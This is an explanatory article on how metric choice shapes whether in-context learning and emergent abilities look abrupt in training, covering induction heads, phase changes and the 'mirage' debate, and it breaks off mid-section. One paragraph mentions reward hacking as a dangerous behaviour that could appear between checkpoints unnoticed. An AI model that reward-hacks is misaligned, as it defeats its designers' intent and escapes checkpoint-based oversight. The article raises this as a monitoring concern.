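# How the choice of metric changes how sudden in-context learning looks during training

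## In-context learning and the claim that it appears suddenly

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use earlier material in its prompt to predict later material better, without any change to the model itself. A newly initialised model lacks this ability and acquires it during training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described its arrival as a "phase change", an abrupt event early in the run. How abrupt it looks depends partly on the metric plotted, so the same training run can show a sudden change on one graph and a gradual change on another.

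### Training, loss and checkpoints

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example. Their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and smaller values to other words. The text supplies the right answer, and the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

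loss = −ln p(correct token)

If the next word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82 nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would have a loss of about 10.8 nats on every token, which is roughly the loss at the start of training. Differences in loss correspond to ratios of probability. If the loss on a token is one nat lower, the model gave that token about 2.7 times the probability, and if it is 0.1 nats lower, about 1.1 times.

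During training, a program repeatedly computes the average loss over a batch of text, then slightly adjusts every weight in the network (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce that loss. Each adjustment is a step, and a long run can have more than a million of them. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at various points in training. Much of what researchers know about how an ability develops comes from testing these checkpoints afterwards. Pythia, a family of open models built for this kind of study, has 154 checkpoints per model size (Xu, 2026, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*). A smooth-looking curve is therefore often a line drawn through separate measurements.

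### Two meanings of in-context learning

One meaning of in-context learning comes from work on GPT-3, the 2020 model that made the term popular. The prompt contains several worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, then a new word for the model to translate. This is few-shot learning, and the usual measure is few-shot accuracy, the share of test questions the model answers correctly. Jurafsky and Martin stress that the weights stay fixed, so only the context and the activity inside the network change.

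In its other meaning, in-context learning is a drop in loss from earlier to later positions in a text, with no particular task involved. Text generally gets easier to predict as it goes on, because names recur and the subject and style settle down, so a model whose loss is lower at later positions is using the context. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) shows this in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Early in training the loss is about the same at every position, and at later checkpoints it slowly declines along the text. Olsson and colleagues adopted this meaning because it does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks, though they concede that it does not isolate any specific behaviour. Their in-context learning score is the gap in loss between an early and a late position.

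Few-shot accuracy and the loss gap are related, but they can depend on different parts of a model. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) places both on a single range that runs from simple memory, through the use of context to resolve linguistic dependencies, to few-shot learning and beyond. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled selected components in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and measured both. Disabling function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, badly damaged few-shot accuracy. Disabling induction heads (the subject of the next few paragraphs) while sparing the top function vector heads reduced accuracy little more than disabling components at random, at least in models above a billion parameters. In models above 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads affected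 the loss gap more than disabling function vector heads did, though the difference shrank with model size. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads earlier in training, so the two abilities are linked in development even where they depend on different parts of the finished model. A claim that "in-context learning appears suddenly" therefore needs to specify whether it concerns few-shot accuracy or the loss gap.

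Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that in-context learning, in the loss-based sense, must eventually appear if training succeeds. In a stationary process, one whose statistics do not drift over time, uncertainty about the next token cannot grow as more of the past becomes available. Training pushes a model's loss at each position down towards that uncertainty, so a successfully trained model must have a loss that does not rise along the text and that falls wherever the longer context is informative. They conclude that in-context learning is a predictable result of next-token training rather than an "exotic emergent property". The argument does not establish how quickly the ability appears during training, and their own toy experiments reproduce a phase transition in the training loss.

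### Induction heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers, most of which contain several attention heads. At each position in the text, a head gives that position and each earlier one a weight, with the weights summing to one, and takes a weighted average of information from them. The weights depend on how well a vector computed at the current position (the query) matches a vector computed at each of these positions (the key). When most of the weight falls on one token, researchers say the head "attends" to it.

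An induction head completes repeated patterns. Given a sequence of the form [A][B] … [A], it attends to the [B] that followed the first [A] and raises the probability that [B] comes next. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the text now reads "Mrs", an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occur together in ordinary text, so it doesn't depend on memorised common pairs. However, Olsson and colleagues found that when models acquired these heads, they got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of the first Harry Potter book, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

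The mechanism takes two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from each position to the one just before it and records what it finds. The position of "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token, "Mrs", with these records. It finds the match at "Dursley", attends there, and copies "Dursley" into the prediction.

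A standard one-layer transformer cannot do this, because the key at "Dursley" would contain no information about the preceding word. The one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained never formed induction heads.

More recent evidence also supports the two-step account. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), removing both previous-token heads from a small language model cut one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01. The account is incomplete, though. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described replacing real heads' attention with idealised versions. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference that removing the previous-token head causes, but a simple matching rule for the induction head recovered only about 65%. Part of the remainder came from matches on two tokens in a row. In larger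 models, some heads that pass the test for induction also match by meaning, for instance between a sentence and its translation.

### The claim of a phase change

Olsson and colleagues found that, in a short window early in training, the model's in-context learning score rises sharply, induction heads form, the loss curve shows a small bump, and the model's predictions as a whole begin to change in a new direction. They saw this in models of many sizes, except those with only one layer. When they altered the architecture so that induction heads could form in a single layer, one-layer models went through the change too, and two-layer models went through it earlier. They call this a "phase change", compare it to ice melting, and also describe it as "abrupt" and "discontinuous".

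Suddenness matters for monitoring training. People test a checkpoint, find an ability missing, and let the run continue. They get warning from the next few checkpoints if the ability develops gradually, but not if it develops fully between two checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues raise this worry about dangerous behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training objective without doing what its designers wanted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that tests on intermediate checkpoints therefore offer limited assurance about the final model.

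### Four senses of "abrupt"

Researchers use loose terms for abrupt gains in ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists "discontinuous dynamics", "phase transitions", "breakthroughs" and "emergence". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the original claims about larger models as claims of "sudden, unexpected" capacities, which combines two separate properties. Together, these terms cover at least four properties.

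**Steep relative to the length of the run.** Most of the change happens in a small fraction of training. Here the choice of denominator does a lot of work. Xu followed the spread of attention sinks, heads that put a disproportionate share of their attention on the first token of a text whatever it is. In a model named OLMo 1B, such heads went from 7% to 70% of all heads between two neighbouring checkpoints in Xu's sample, and Xu calls this a sharp phase transition. Those checkpoints lie 147 billion tokens apart. Pythia 1B, where Xu reports a gradual ramp, trained on about 300 billion tokens in total. The OLMo jump fills at most 5% of a run of three trillion tokens, but it could have filled half of Pythia's. (It may also have been far quicker than 147 billion tokens; with nothing sampled in between, there is no telling.)

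The metric barely moves for a long time, called a plateau, and then rises sharply. The model may still be learning during the plateau. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training texts contributed most to the formation of induction heads and found them spread evenly over the run, even though the heads' scores jumped. Influential texts from early, middle or late stages all worked when moved into the window of the jump, and the heads still developed when 95% of the training samples in that window were masked. The paper interprets this as steady accumulation up to a threshold. The results are stronger evidence against a special batch of data triggering the jump than for a hidden build-up, because an even supply of useful text does not by itself show that the circuit was growing evenly.

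**Unpredictable.** Nobody could have said in advance when the change would come. A steep rise can still be predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the step at which induction heads begin to form, where B is the number of text sequences per step and C is the length of each in tokens:

step of onset ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

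With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps. Across models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, predicted and observed onsets, counted in tokens, correlated at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. Some of that correlation arises because both token counts include the number of tokens per step as a factor. The exponents also come from completed runs, and the formula predicts only the onset, not the slope of the rise, which varied with context length and with how often word pairs repeated in the training text. Even so, the formula shows that a forecast can use batch size and context length, which are known before training starts, instead of extrapolating from a plateau that gives little indication of when the rise will begin.

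A change is **literally discontinuous** if the quantity jumps from one value to another with nothing in between. This is unlikely in training, because each step changes the weights only slightly and the model's probabilities vary smoothly with the weights. Apart from occasional instabilities, the model makes nearly the same predictions before and after a step. A score that counts only right and wrong answers can still flip on a single question in one step, but this is because the score is rounded. Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" without assuming discontinuity, which is also the sensible way to read the 2022 claim. The current dispute is about steepness, flatness and predictability.

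### Putting a number on steepness

Two quantities make "steep" precise enough to compare across metrics. The transition width is the training time a metric takes to go from 10% to 90% of its total change. The relative width divides this by the time at which the change is half complete:

width = t90 − t10

relative width = (t90 − t10) / t50

Suppose an attention head's score on an induction test rises from 0.02 to 0.82 over a 10,000-step run, a total change of 0.80. It passes 0.10 (10% of the way) at step 900, 0.42 (half) at step 1,200 and 0.74 (90%) at step 1,500. The width is 600 steps and the relative width is 600 / 1,200 = 0.5. On a graph of the run, the rise takes up 6% of the horizontal axis. If the run continues to 150,000 steps and the score holds steady, the same rise takes up 0.4% of the axis and looks vertical, but its relative width is still 0.5.

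Another ability might pass the same marks at steps 60,000, 80,000 and 100,000. Its width would be 40,000 steps, nearly 70 times as large, but its relative width would again be 0.5. The two changes are equally abrupt relative to the training already done, but the second is far more gradual when measured in steps. Neither measure is obviously the right one.

Both measures need a metric that is stable at the start and end of the run. If a score keeps rising slowly, its 90% mark moves later the longer the run continues, and the transition seems wider. A small relative width does imply a period before t10 in which little of the change happened, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted the timing.

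Different metrics can also give different results for the same training run. Aoyama and colleagues plotted four measures of induction while a 125-million-parameter model trained. All four changed abruptly at around the same time, but accuracy rose slightly later than the rest because it does not change as the correct token climbs from last place among 50,257 candidates to second. The dispute over "emergent abilities" in larger models involves a similar point, that some apparent jumps become continuous under a more continuous metric. For in-context learning during training, the question is which features of a curve come from the model and which come from how researchers scored and plotted it.

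## How a scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a jump

The dispute over emergent abilities started with comparisons between models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than random guessing while models above a certain size did far better. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed that the models' predictions may improve steadily with size, and that the jump may come from the rule researchers use to score them. Their argument starts from a short calculation, which also applies to training if training time replaces model size as the variable.

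### From loss to exact match

Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law of N, the number of weights in the model:

loss = (N / c)^α, with α below zero

The constant c is the model size at which the loss is one nat. Schaeffer and colleagues chose a power law because measured losses often follow one, though their argument does not need this exact form. Since the loss is −ln p, the probability of the right token is

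p = exp(−loss)

Now take a task whose answer is L tokens long, such as a sum with L digits. Exact match gives 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

exact match ≈ p^L

A more lenient rule is token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. Counting replacements only, its expected value is

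edit distance ≈ L × (1 − p)

Edit distance is proportional to the error rate, so halving the error rate halves the distance. Under exact match, however, a model that gets each token right half the time scores about 3% on five-token answers, and one that gets each token right 90% of the time scores 59%.

N does not have to be a model size in these formulas. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines an ability score over a sequence of models that may differ in scale, training time or some other quantity, and successive checkpoints of one run are such a sequence. So here D, the number of tokens the model has trained on so far, replaces N, and a replaces |α|. The table below uses illustrative values of c = 1 billion tokens, a = 0.5 and five-token answers. These values suit a task with a single right answer, where the loss can approach zero.

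| Training tokens | Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 3.16 | 4% | 0.00001% | 4.8 |
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 73% | 21% | 1.4 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.03 | 97% | 85% | 0.2 |

The loss falls by a factor of about 3.2 from each row to the next. A plot of exact match alone would show scores near zero at the first two checkpoints and then a climb to 61% over the next two.

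It is tempting to conclude that exact match makes the curve steeper. On a logarithmic axis, it doesn't. Putting the power law into p^L gives

p^L = exp(−L × (D / c)^(−a)) = exp(−(D / (L^(1/a) × c))^(−a))

The right-hand side is the one-token formula with c replaced by L^(1/a) × c, so on a logarithmic axis the five-token curve has the same shape as the one-token curve but sits further right. With a = 0.5 and L = 5, the factor is 5², or 25, so the model reaches 37% on single tokens at 1 billion training tokens and on whole answers at 25 billion. The factor depends heavily on the exponent, and with a = 0.1 it would be 5^10, or nearly ten million.

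The shift multiplies the number of tokens needed to reach each score by 25, so the transition keeps the same relative width and becomes 25 times wider in tokens. By either measure, exact match doesn't make the change more abrupt. The change looks sudden because of which part of the curve falls within the experiment's range. The curve has a short foot and a long shoulder. With a = 0.5, going from 1% to 10% takes 4 times as many tokens, from 10% to 50% takes 11 times as many, and from 50% to 90% takes 43 times as many. Between 1 and 100 billion tokens, the one-token curve is mostly on its shoulder, while the five-token curve is at its foot and so appears to rise suddenly.

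A small test set makes the early part of the curve look flatter than it is. At 1 billion tokens, the model in the table gets 0.7% of answers entirely right, so it has about an even chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as a limit on resolution, because a test cannot distinguish accuracies much smaller than one divided by the number of questions from zero. At 0.1 billion tokens, the true rate is about one in seven million, which is too low for any practical test to detect.

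### A steady rise in log-odds

The power law makes learning very slow in its later stages, and changes during training are often much faster. A second example uses the log-odds of the right token, ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds of zero mean a probability of one half, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose they rise at a constant rate r. The probability then follows an S-shaped curve, and some algebra gives the time that each score takes to go from 10% to 90%:

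- one token: 4.39 / r
- all of five tokens: 3.31 / r
- all of twenty tokens: 3.14 / r

The width never drops below 3.08 / r, about 70% of the one-token value, however long the answer is. Exact match sharpens the rise only modestly here, and its larger effect is to delay it. The halfway point comes 1.91 / r later for five-token answers than for one-token answers, and 3.34 / r later for twenty-token answers.

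To compare these scores with the loss, suppose the model starts with equal probability on each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The log-odds then start at −10.8, and we assume they rise by one unit every 1,000 steps.

| Metric | 10% of change | Half | 90% of change | Width in steps | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on one token | 1,080 | 5,420 | 10,160 | 9,070 | 1.67 |
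| Probability of one token | 8,630 | 10,820 | 13,020 | 4,390 | 0.41 |
| Exact match, five tokens | 11,360 | 12,730 | 14,670 | 3,310 | 0.26 |
| Exact match, twenty tokens | 12,930 | 14,170 | 16,070 | 3,140 | 0.22 |

Most of the sharpening happens between the first two rows, before exact match is applied. While the probability is small, the loss nearly equals the negative log-odds, so it falls in a straight line from the first step. By the time the probability reaches 10%, the loss has dropped from 10.8 to 2.3 nats, almost 80% of its total fall. Loss and probability are both continuous, and each can be calculated from the other, yet the relative width of the loss curve is four times that of the probability curve. Replacing a thresholded metric with a continuous one therefore does not guarantee a gradual curve.

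Accuracy on a single question changes more abruptly than any row of the table. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the usual way to compute exact match, which is to check whether each token of the target is the model's most probable choice at that position. The score for one question is therefore 0 up to some checkpoint and 1 after it, unless the model later gets the question wrong again. In the example, the right token becomes the top choice by step 10,820 at the latest, because no other token can then have a higher probability, but the loss has been falling throughout those steps.

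The formula p^L describes a model that samples its answer from its probabilities. For a model that always picks its top choice, benchmark accuracy is the share of questions on which that choice has switched from wrong to right so far. Zhao writes this as the probability that a hidden continuous score exceeds a threshold. If the scores for most questions cross the threshold at about the same time, accuracy rises steeply, even though every score has risen smoothly.

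### Tests on language and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic, where earlier work had reported jumps in performance for GPT-3 and related models. They asked four models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump with model size. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved smoothly. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies, although they acknowledge that the assumption of independent errors is false.

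Scoring the same outputs with two metrics isolates the effect of the metric, because both curves come from the same models. The smooth curves show that improvement was spread over the range of model sizes. But with only four sizes, and a 26-fold gap between the largest two, they can't rule out an abrupt change between two tested sizes.

The team next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, only four had produced a claimed emergent ability in a list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand. Two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the claims. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. This concentration is what one would expect if scoring causes jumps, but interpreting the percentage requires knowing how many tasks use those two metrics. If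 most tasks do, most claims will involve them whatever the cause.

The team could again rescore outputs for LaMDA, a family of Google models, because those outputs were available. They took tasks that showed an apparent jump under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, which for a question with two outcomes is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right one. The jumps disappeared. This is somewhat weaker evidence than the arithmetic result, because a falling Brier score does not always mean improvement on the task, as Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. A model that puts all its probability on one of two options, and is right half the time, has an average score of 0.5. If it learns only to give each option 50%, its score drops to 0.25, even though it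 is no better at picking the right option.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. One experiment, based on a design from research on in-context learning, used transformers that read a sequence of handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, each paired with its label. Accuracy on single images rose steadily with model size. When they gave credit only if the model classified every image in a sequence correctly, the same models appeared to acquire the ability suddenly as size increased. In another experiment, they trained networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and counted a reconstruction as successful only if its error was below a chosen cutoff. Average error fell smoothly with size, but the number of successes jumped.

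The image experiments establish that a scoring rule alone can create a convincing jump. They don't settle whether scoring created the jumps reported for language models, and the paper's claim about this weakened between versions. The May 2023 preprint said that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". The conference version called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". It also said that the paper was not claiming language models "cannot display emergent abilities", only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages induced by researcher analyses".

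Wei and colleagues had already found evidence on the other side when they rescored three text-generation tasks with metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping stretches of words between the model's answer and a reference. All three tasks still showed a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in an appendix that these metrics are sharp too. BLEU multiplies together the overlaps for stretches of one, two, three and four words, so an answer with no matching four-word stretch scores zero however many single words match. They backed this with simulations in which a small increase in the error rate made both BLEU and ROUGE fall steeply. This is a fair answer to the objection, but it doesn't show that those three tasks improved smoothly.

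### Was the loss already falling?

The worked examples suggest a more direct test of whether a jump comes only from scoring. If it does, the loss on the same test items should already be falling before the jump and should not start falling faster when it happens. In the log-odds example, the loss falls at a constant rate and then levels off, while in the power-law example it flattens throughout when plotted on a logarithmic axis.

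If a model samples its answers, its chance of an exact match on a question is exactly exp(−total loss), where the total loss is the sum of the losses on the right answer's tokens, each computed given the correct tokens before it. This holds even if the tokens are not independent. Any sudden change in the success rate on a question must therefore come either from a sudden change in its loss or from the exponential. The formula applies to each question separately, not to the average loss over several questions. For example, if two questions have total losses of 0.1 and 9.9 nats, applying the formula to their average of 5 nats gives a success rate of 0.7%, while the actual average success rate is 45%.

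Wei and colleagues ran a version of the test across model sizes before the mirage paper appeared. On all six BIG-Bench tasks that they considered emergent for LaMDA and tested, the loss improved among models whose scores were still near random. They concluded that the usual scores can mask progress, but also that the loss did not show where the jump would come.

On the three tasks that required the model to write out an answer, the loss also had an "elbow" at the size where the score took off. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei pointed out that the loss has a large kink on one of these tasks, transliteration into the International Phonetic Alphabet. Scoring with exact match or BLEU cannot cause a kink in the loss, so the choice of metric explains at most part of that jump. The kink may still be due to a difference in training data rather than size,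 because the LaMDA model with 137 billion parameters trained on 674 billion tokens and the one with 29 billion parameters on only 132 billion. Comparing checkpoints from a single run avoids this problem.

Loss can also fall before the jump without the model getting better at the task, so the fall is limited evidence of hidden progress. Suppose a model is learning addition, with one token per digit. If it learns only that the answer consists of digits, and gives each of the ten the same probability, its loss per token falls from 10.8 to 2.3 nats. That is most of the possible improvement, but the model still cannot add. A better control compares the loss on the right answer with the loss on wrong answers of the same form. Progress on addition would appear as a gap between the two.

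As LaMDA models grew, their loss on the multiple-choice tasks in the 2022 study fell for both the right and wrong options. The two losses diverged only once the models reached a certain size, and accuracy rose substantially around that size. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) describes a similar divergence on tasks with sudden gains, but over the course of training. On these tasks, the early fall in loss came partly from a general improvement that didn't help the model choose the right option.

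*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why the wrong options matter so much in multiple-choice scoring. An evaluator divides the probability of the right option by the total probability of all the listed options, and gives credit if the right option has the largest share. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the right option and 0.01 to each of three wrong ones, so it answers correctly. At a later checkpoint, it assigns 0.04 to the right option, 0.05 to one wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other two. The loss on the right option has fallen by 0.69 nats, but the model now gets the question wrong because a wrong option has the largest share.

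They measured how much this matters on twelve benchmarks, using five model families, including Pythia. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated above 0.75 with training compute on about 90% of questions. When the right answer's probability was divided by the total probability of the listed options, the correlation was that high on only about 40% of questions. The Brier score did not restore the relationship, and accuracy weakened it further. So the 2023 method of replacing a thresholded metric with a continuous one can remove a visible jump and still leave performance hard to predict.

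The test also requires loss on the test items themselves, not the average loss on general text that developers track during training. Du and colleagues note that the two losses have the same form but are not equal, because the average covers every token of every document. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models given continued training in Basque had equal loss on held-out Basque text, but only the one whose training data also included English gained eight points of accuracy between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The other model's accuracy never rose sharply.

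### Tasks in which every step must succeed

A jump that passes the test may still matter even if the loss on the right answers, compared with wrong ones, was improving steadily. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares the model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows continuously with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply, and that probability matters to anyone who needs the athlete to get over the hurdle.

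Barak accepts that many jumps disappear under another metric, but denies that this makes all emergent abilities mirages. Many tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a model to get every step right, and one error can send the rest off course. For these tasks, p^L reflects what the task requires. A proof fails if 5% of its steps are wrong, as does a program with one line that doesn't compile. Wei similarly argues that a user who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, so partial credit for 37 is of little use.

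A more difficult objection is that the 2023 paper may not help researchers predict new abilities. Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming" in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article about the paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. That would follow if researchers could divide a task into steps, measure the success rate on each, and multiply the rates. Barak doubts that they can do so in general, since people often don't know how a complex task breaks down until they have solved it. Researchers might then forecast a model's loss precisely and still know little about which new tasks it will be able to do. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the paper did not explain how to predict which metrics would show abrupt improvement,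 or when.

Such a forecast would be fragile even for a task with known steps, because an error of a percentage point or two in the per-step success rate p can greatly change p^L, the success rate on the whole task. With 100 steps, a per-step success rate of 95% gives 0.6% overall, 98% gives 13%, and 99.5% gives 61%.

### Why one smooth metric cannot settle the matter

For any score that rises throughout training, some metric makes the jumps vanish, even if the model changed abruptly. Let m(t) be such a score, and define a new score that converts each value of m back into the time at which the run reached it. The new score plotted against time is a straight line. The mirage argument is often summarised as the finding that jumps vanish under a suitable metric, but that finding alone does not show that the model changed gradually.

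In the log-odds example, the probability of the right token follows an S-shaped curve, and converting it to log-odds gives a straight line. Rescaling would also work on the induction head discussed earlier, whose score went from 10% to 90% of its total change in 600 steps. A scale that squeezed the middle values together and stretched out the ends would make the head's development look perfectly even, without changing the model or when it learned what.

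It is just as easy to make steady improvement look like a jump, as the image experiments demonstrated. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper remarked that if every linear-looking metric can be made nonlinear, and emergence means only nonlinearity, then claims of emergence become trivial. Others in the thread argued over which metrics are more natural. Critics pointed out that researchers had chosen accuracy before anyone knew what the curves would look like, but had brought in edit distance afterwards to explain the jumps away. A defender replied that giving partial credit for nearly correct answers is not an unusual idea, and predicted that edit distance and the Brier score would keep showing gradual progress on most benchmarks.

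That prediction is the right kind of evidence, because a rescaling fitted to one finished run need not straighten the next one. A smooth metric is stronger evidence of gradual improvement if researchers choose it in advance and it stays smooth on other tasks and runs. The evidence is stronger still if the metric forecasts the score people care about, though Wei said he had not seen a smooth substitute do this for exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. Loss is better evidence than most alternatives because training reduces it directly and nobody picked it to make these curves look gradual. It is still not a neutral choice, since probability is an equally simple function of the same prediction and rises four times as abruptly in the log-odds example.

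Rescaling can make a very slow rise visible, but it cannot turn a constant into a rise, because any function of a constant is also constant. If the loss on the test items stays flat and then falls, as it does in some small models trained on artificial tasks, no transformation of that loss will reveal progress during the plateau. Evidence of earlier learning would have to come from a different measurement, such as one taken inside the network.

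## The in-context learning score

The in-context learning score, which Olsson and colleagues used to date the phase change, is continuous. It is the difference between two average losses and doesn't mark answers as right or wrong, so a threshold cannot have produced its jump. The formula could still affect the shape of the curve, because subtracting one loss from the other removes whatever they have in common.

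### Computing the score

Olsson and colleagues computed the score for each checkpoint in four steps:

1. They drew 10,000 texts of 512 tokens at random from the dataset, and used the same texts for every checkpoint of every model.
2. They ran the checkpoint on each text and recorded its loss on every token.
3. They averaged the losses by position, so that the average for the 50th position, for example, covered the 50th token of all 10,000 texts.
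4. They took the difference between the averages at the 50th and 500th positions.

score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

The 2022 paper is inconsistent about the order of subtraction. With the order used here, a higher score means more in-context learning. An untrained model scores about zero because it predicts equally badly at every position. A score of 0.4 nats means that the geometric mean, over texts, of the probability the model gives the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.

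Olsson and colleagues call the choice of the 50th and 500th tokens "somewhat arbitrary". The 500th is near the end of a 512-token text. By the 50th, a reader would already know basic facts such as the language and the type of document, so the score mostly leaves out the benefit of learning those.

Later researchers have averaged over a range of positions to reduce noise. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) compares positions 40 to 60 with positions 450 to 550. Noise is unlikely to explain the original jump, though. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, an average over 10,000 of them has a standard error of 0.03 nats, and the jump was around ten times that. Much of the sampling error is also the same at every checkpoint because the same texts are reused, and this shared error moves the whole curve up or down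 without changing its shape.

### Results in 34 models

Olsson and colleagues trained or analysed 34 models, with one training run each. Twenty-four were small, with one to six layers. Half of these had only attention heads, and the other half also had MLPs, the blocks in a standard transformer that process each position separately. They trained one set of small models on a broad mixture of text and another on internet books alone. Six larger models had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters, and the last four were part of an experiment on architecture.

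In models with more than one layer, the score stayed below 0.15 nats until roughly 2.5 billion training tokens, rose to about 0.4 nats by roughly 5 billion, and stayed there for the rest of training. More than 75% of the final score appeared within this window, which was perhaps 1–2% of the run for the large models. The score after the rise was nearly the same in all of these models, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. The one-layer models never showed a comparable rise.

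The window's timing depends on the training set-up. In the small models, the change came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox found the steepest rise in Pythia models between 1 and 2 billion tokens. They also trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture, and the scores of the one-layer and two-layer versions began to diverge between 32 and 64 million tokens. These differences are consistent with a later finding by Aoyama and colleagues that batch size and context length largely determine when induction heads form.

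In the 2022 study, the researchers used the slope of the score to decide where the window began and ended, then marked the same window on their graphs of other metrics. The score is therefore the reference point for the claim that several things changed at once. For the larger models, each checkpoint came at twice the training steps of the one before, so the window spans only about one interval between checkpoints. The small models had far more closely spaced checkpoints, so they provide better evidence about the shape of the rise.

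A change in the training settings could also cause a jump. Olsson and colleagues report that the window does not appear to match any scheduled change. But according to the paper's model details, the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment, was still increasing in the small models when the score began to rise. It increased over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the score began to rise at around 1 billion. The increase in learning rate may have affected the timing or steepness of the rise, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and no such rise.

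### The smeared-key experiment

The one-layer result fits the idea that induction heads cause the jump, since a standard one-layer model cannot form them. But one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many other ways, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to let a single layer form induction heads.

In a standard model, an earlier head has to supply the key at "Dursley" with information about the preceding word. The modified models instead have "smeared" keys, which mix each key with the one before it:

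new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1, during training. If s is close to 0, the new key at "Dursley" is mostly the old key for "Mrs". When "Mrs" comes up again, the head can match it with this key, attend to "Dursley" and copy it, all within one layer.

Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys and compared them with ordinary models of the same sizes. The score of the one-layer model with smeared keys rose much as it does in deeper models, but the ordinary one-layer model's did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through the change earlier than the ordinary one.

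This is the study's best evidence that the jump isn't a product of the formula. The researchers trained both models in each pair the same way and scored them at the same two positions, so a change inside the model determined whether and when the score jumped. Barez and colleagues also point out that the experiment supports a causal claim that disabling heads in a finished model cannot. Smearing the keys changes whether and when the mechanism can form, while disabling a head shows only that the finished model depends on it.

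The experiment does less to isolate the role of induction heads. Smeared keys give every head easy access to the preceding token, which could also help the model use context in other ways. Olsson and colleagues describe induction heads as the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning, and accept that larger models may have other mechanisms. They tried smeared keys only in models with one or two layers.

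### Do the chosen positions create the jump?

A jump might still depend on the choice of the 50th and 500th tokens for the comparison. Olsson and colleagues made two checks that address different questions.

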